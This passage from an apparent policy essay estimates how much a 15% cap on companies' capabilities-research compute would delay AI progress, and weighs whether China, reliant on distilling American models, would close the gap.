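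Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A simple calculation shows why such a large cut would gain so little time. Reducing the share from 64% to 15% divides the compute for capabilities research by about 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 4x a year and the share stays at 15%, research compute returns to its old level after ln 4.3 / ln 4 years, or slightly more than one year. It then keeps growing as fast as before, about a year behind its old path.

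| Growth in total compute | Delay if the share falls from 64% to 32% | To 15% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| 2.5x a year | 9 months | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5x a year | 1.7 years | 3.6 years | 10 years |

The same cap would delay progress for much longer if it were imposed after compute growth had slowed, but by then AI might already be doing most of its own research. The delay could also be shorter than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that progress depends only on compute. A company under a cap would still have its existing models and methods and could keep improving them.

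Companies might accept a compute cap more readily than a pause, because they could sell the freed capacity. Anthropic's customers already want more than it can supply. But the extra revenue could pay for more chips, which would shorten the delay unless the cap became stricter over time.

According to the proposal, a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and governments should use that time to set up stronger rules. The proposal was published quickly, without much confidence in the details. The line between capabilities research and other work is especially hard to draw, and companies would have a strong incentive to label capabilities work as safety research.

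### Whether China would catch up

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would continue at full speed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." By that reasoning, the United States would lose its lead if it delayed for a year.

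A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that this overlooks how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. It estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. Chinese companies train their models on answers from American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after it goes on sale. They would therefore have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

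Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers close half of that gap. Saif Khan, a policy researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which puts the current gap at three to six months and says it could almost double without distillation.

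The same figures give a rough idea of how much of its lead the United States would lose under the 15% cap. If American and Chinese developers now devote the same share of their compute to capabilities research, the cap would cut the American advantage in that compute from 16 times to nearly four times (16 divided by 4.3). On a log scale, that is a little under half the present advantage, so the lead that compute alone supports would shrink from 13 months to about six. Distillation could halve it again. This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it.

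By ChinaTalk's conversion, though, the cap would delay American progress by only about seven months, because having 16 times the compute equals a lead of 13 months. At a conversion rate of 4x a year, the same advantage would equal a two-year lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years. If a given compute advantage equals more time, the cap would delay progress for longer, but the United States would also have a larger lead to give up.

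The United States would probably lose less of its lead by delaying releases. If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it, while the Americans could keep using it for research. ChinaTalk suggests this might even widen the gap. But delaying releases would do little to slow the most advanced AI.

The argument that China depends on American AI has several weaknesses. There is little evidence on distillation, and American companies are already restricting it. Anthropic says early results suggest that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, Chinese companies will fall further behind now, but they will also have less to lose from an American slowdown. They might become more original too. AI Under Heaven's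 *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought that copying Claude would make it hard to surpass Claude.

The American advantage in compute could also shrink if China made or imported more advanced chips. A lead measured in months would matter less if AI research became self-sustaining, because a Chinese developer that reached that point while American companies were holding back could move ahead much faster than past trends suggest. This is the strongest reason not to use up the whole lead, although a Chinese developer with less compute could run fewer experiments.

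Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei assumes. But a larger lead might not make a slowdown politically easier. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer.
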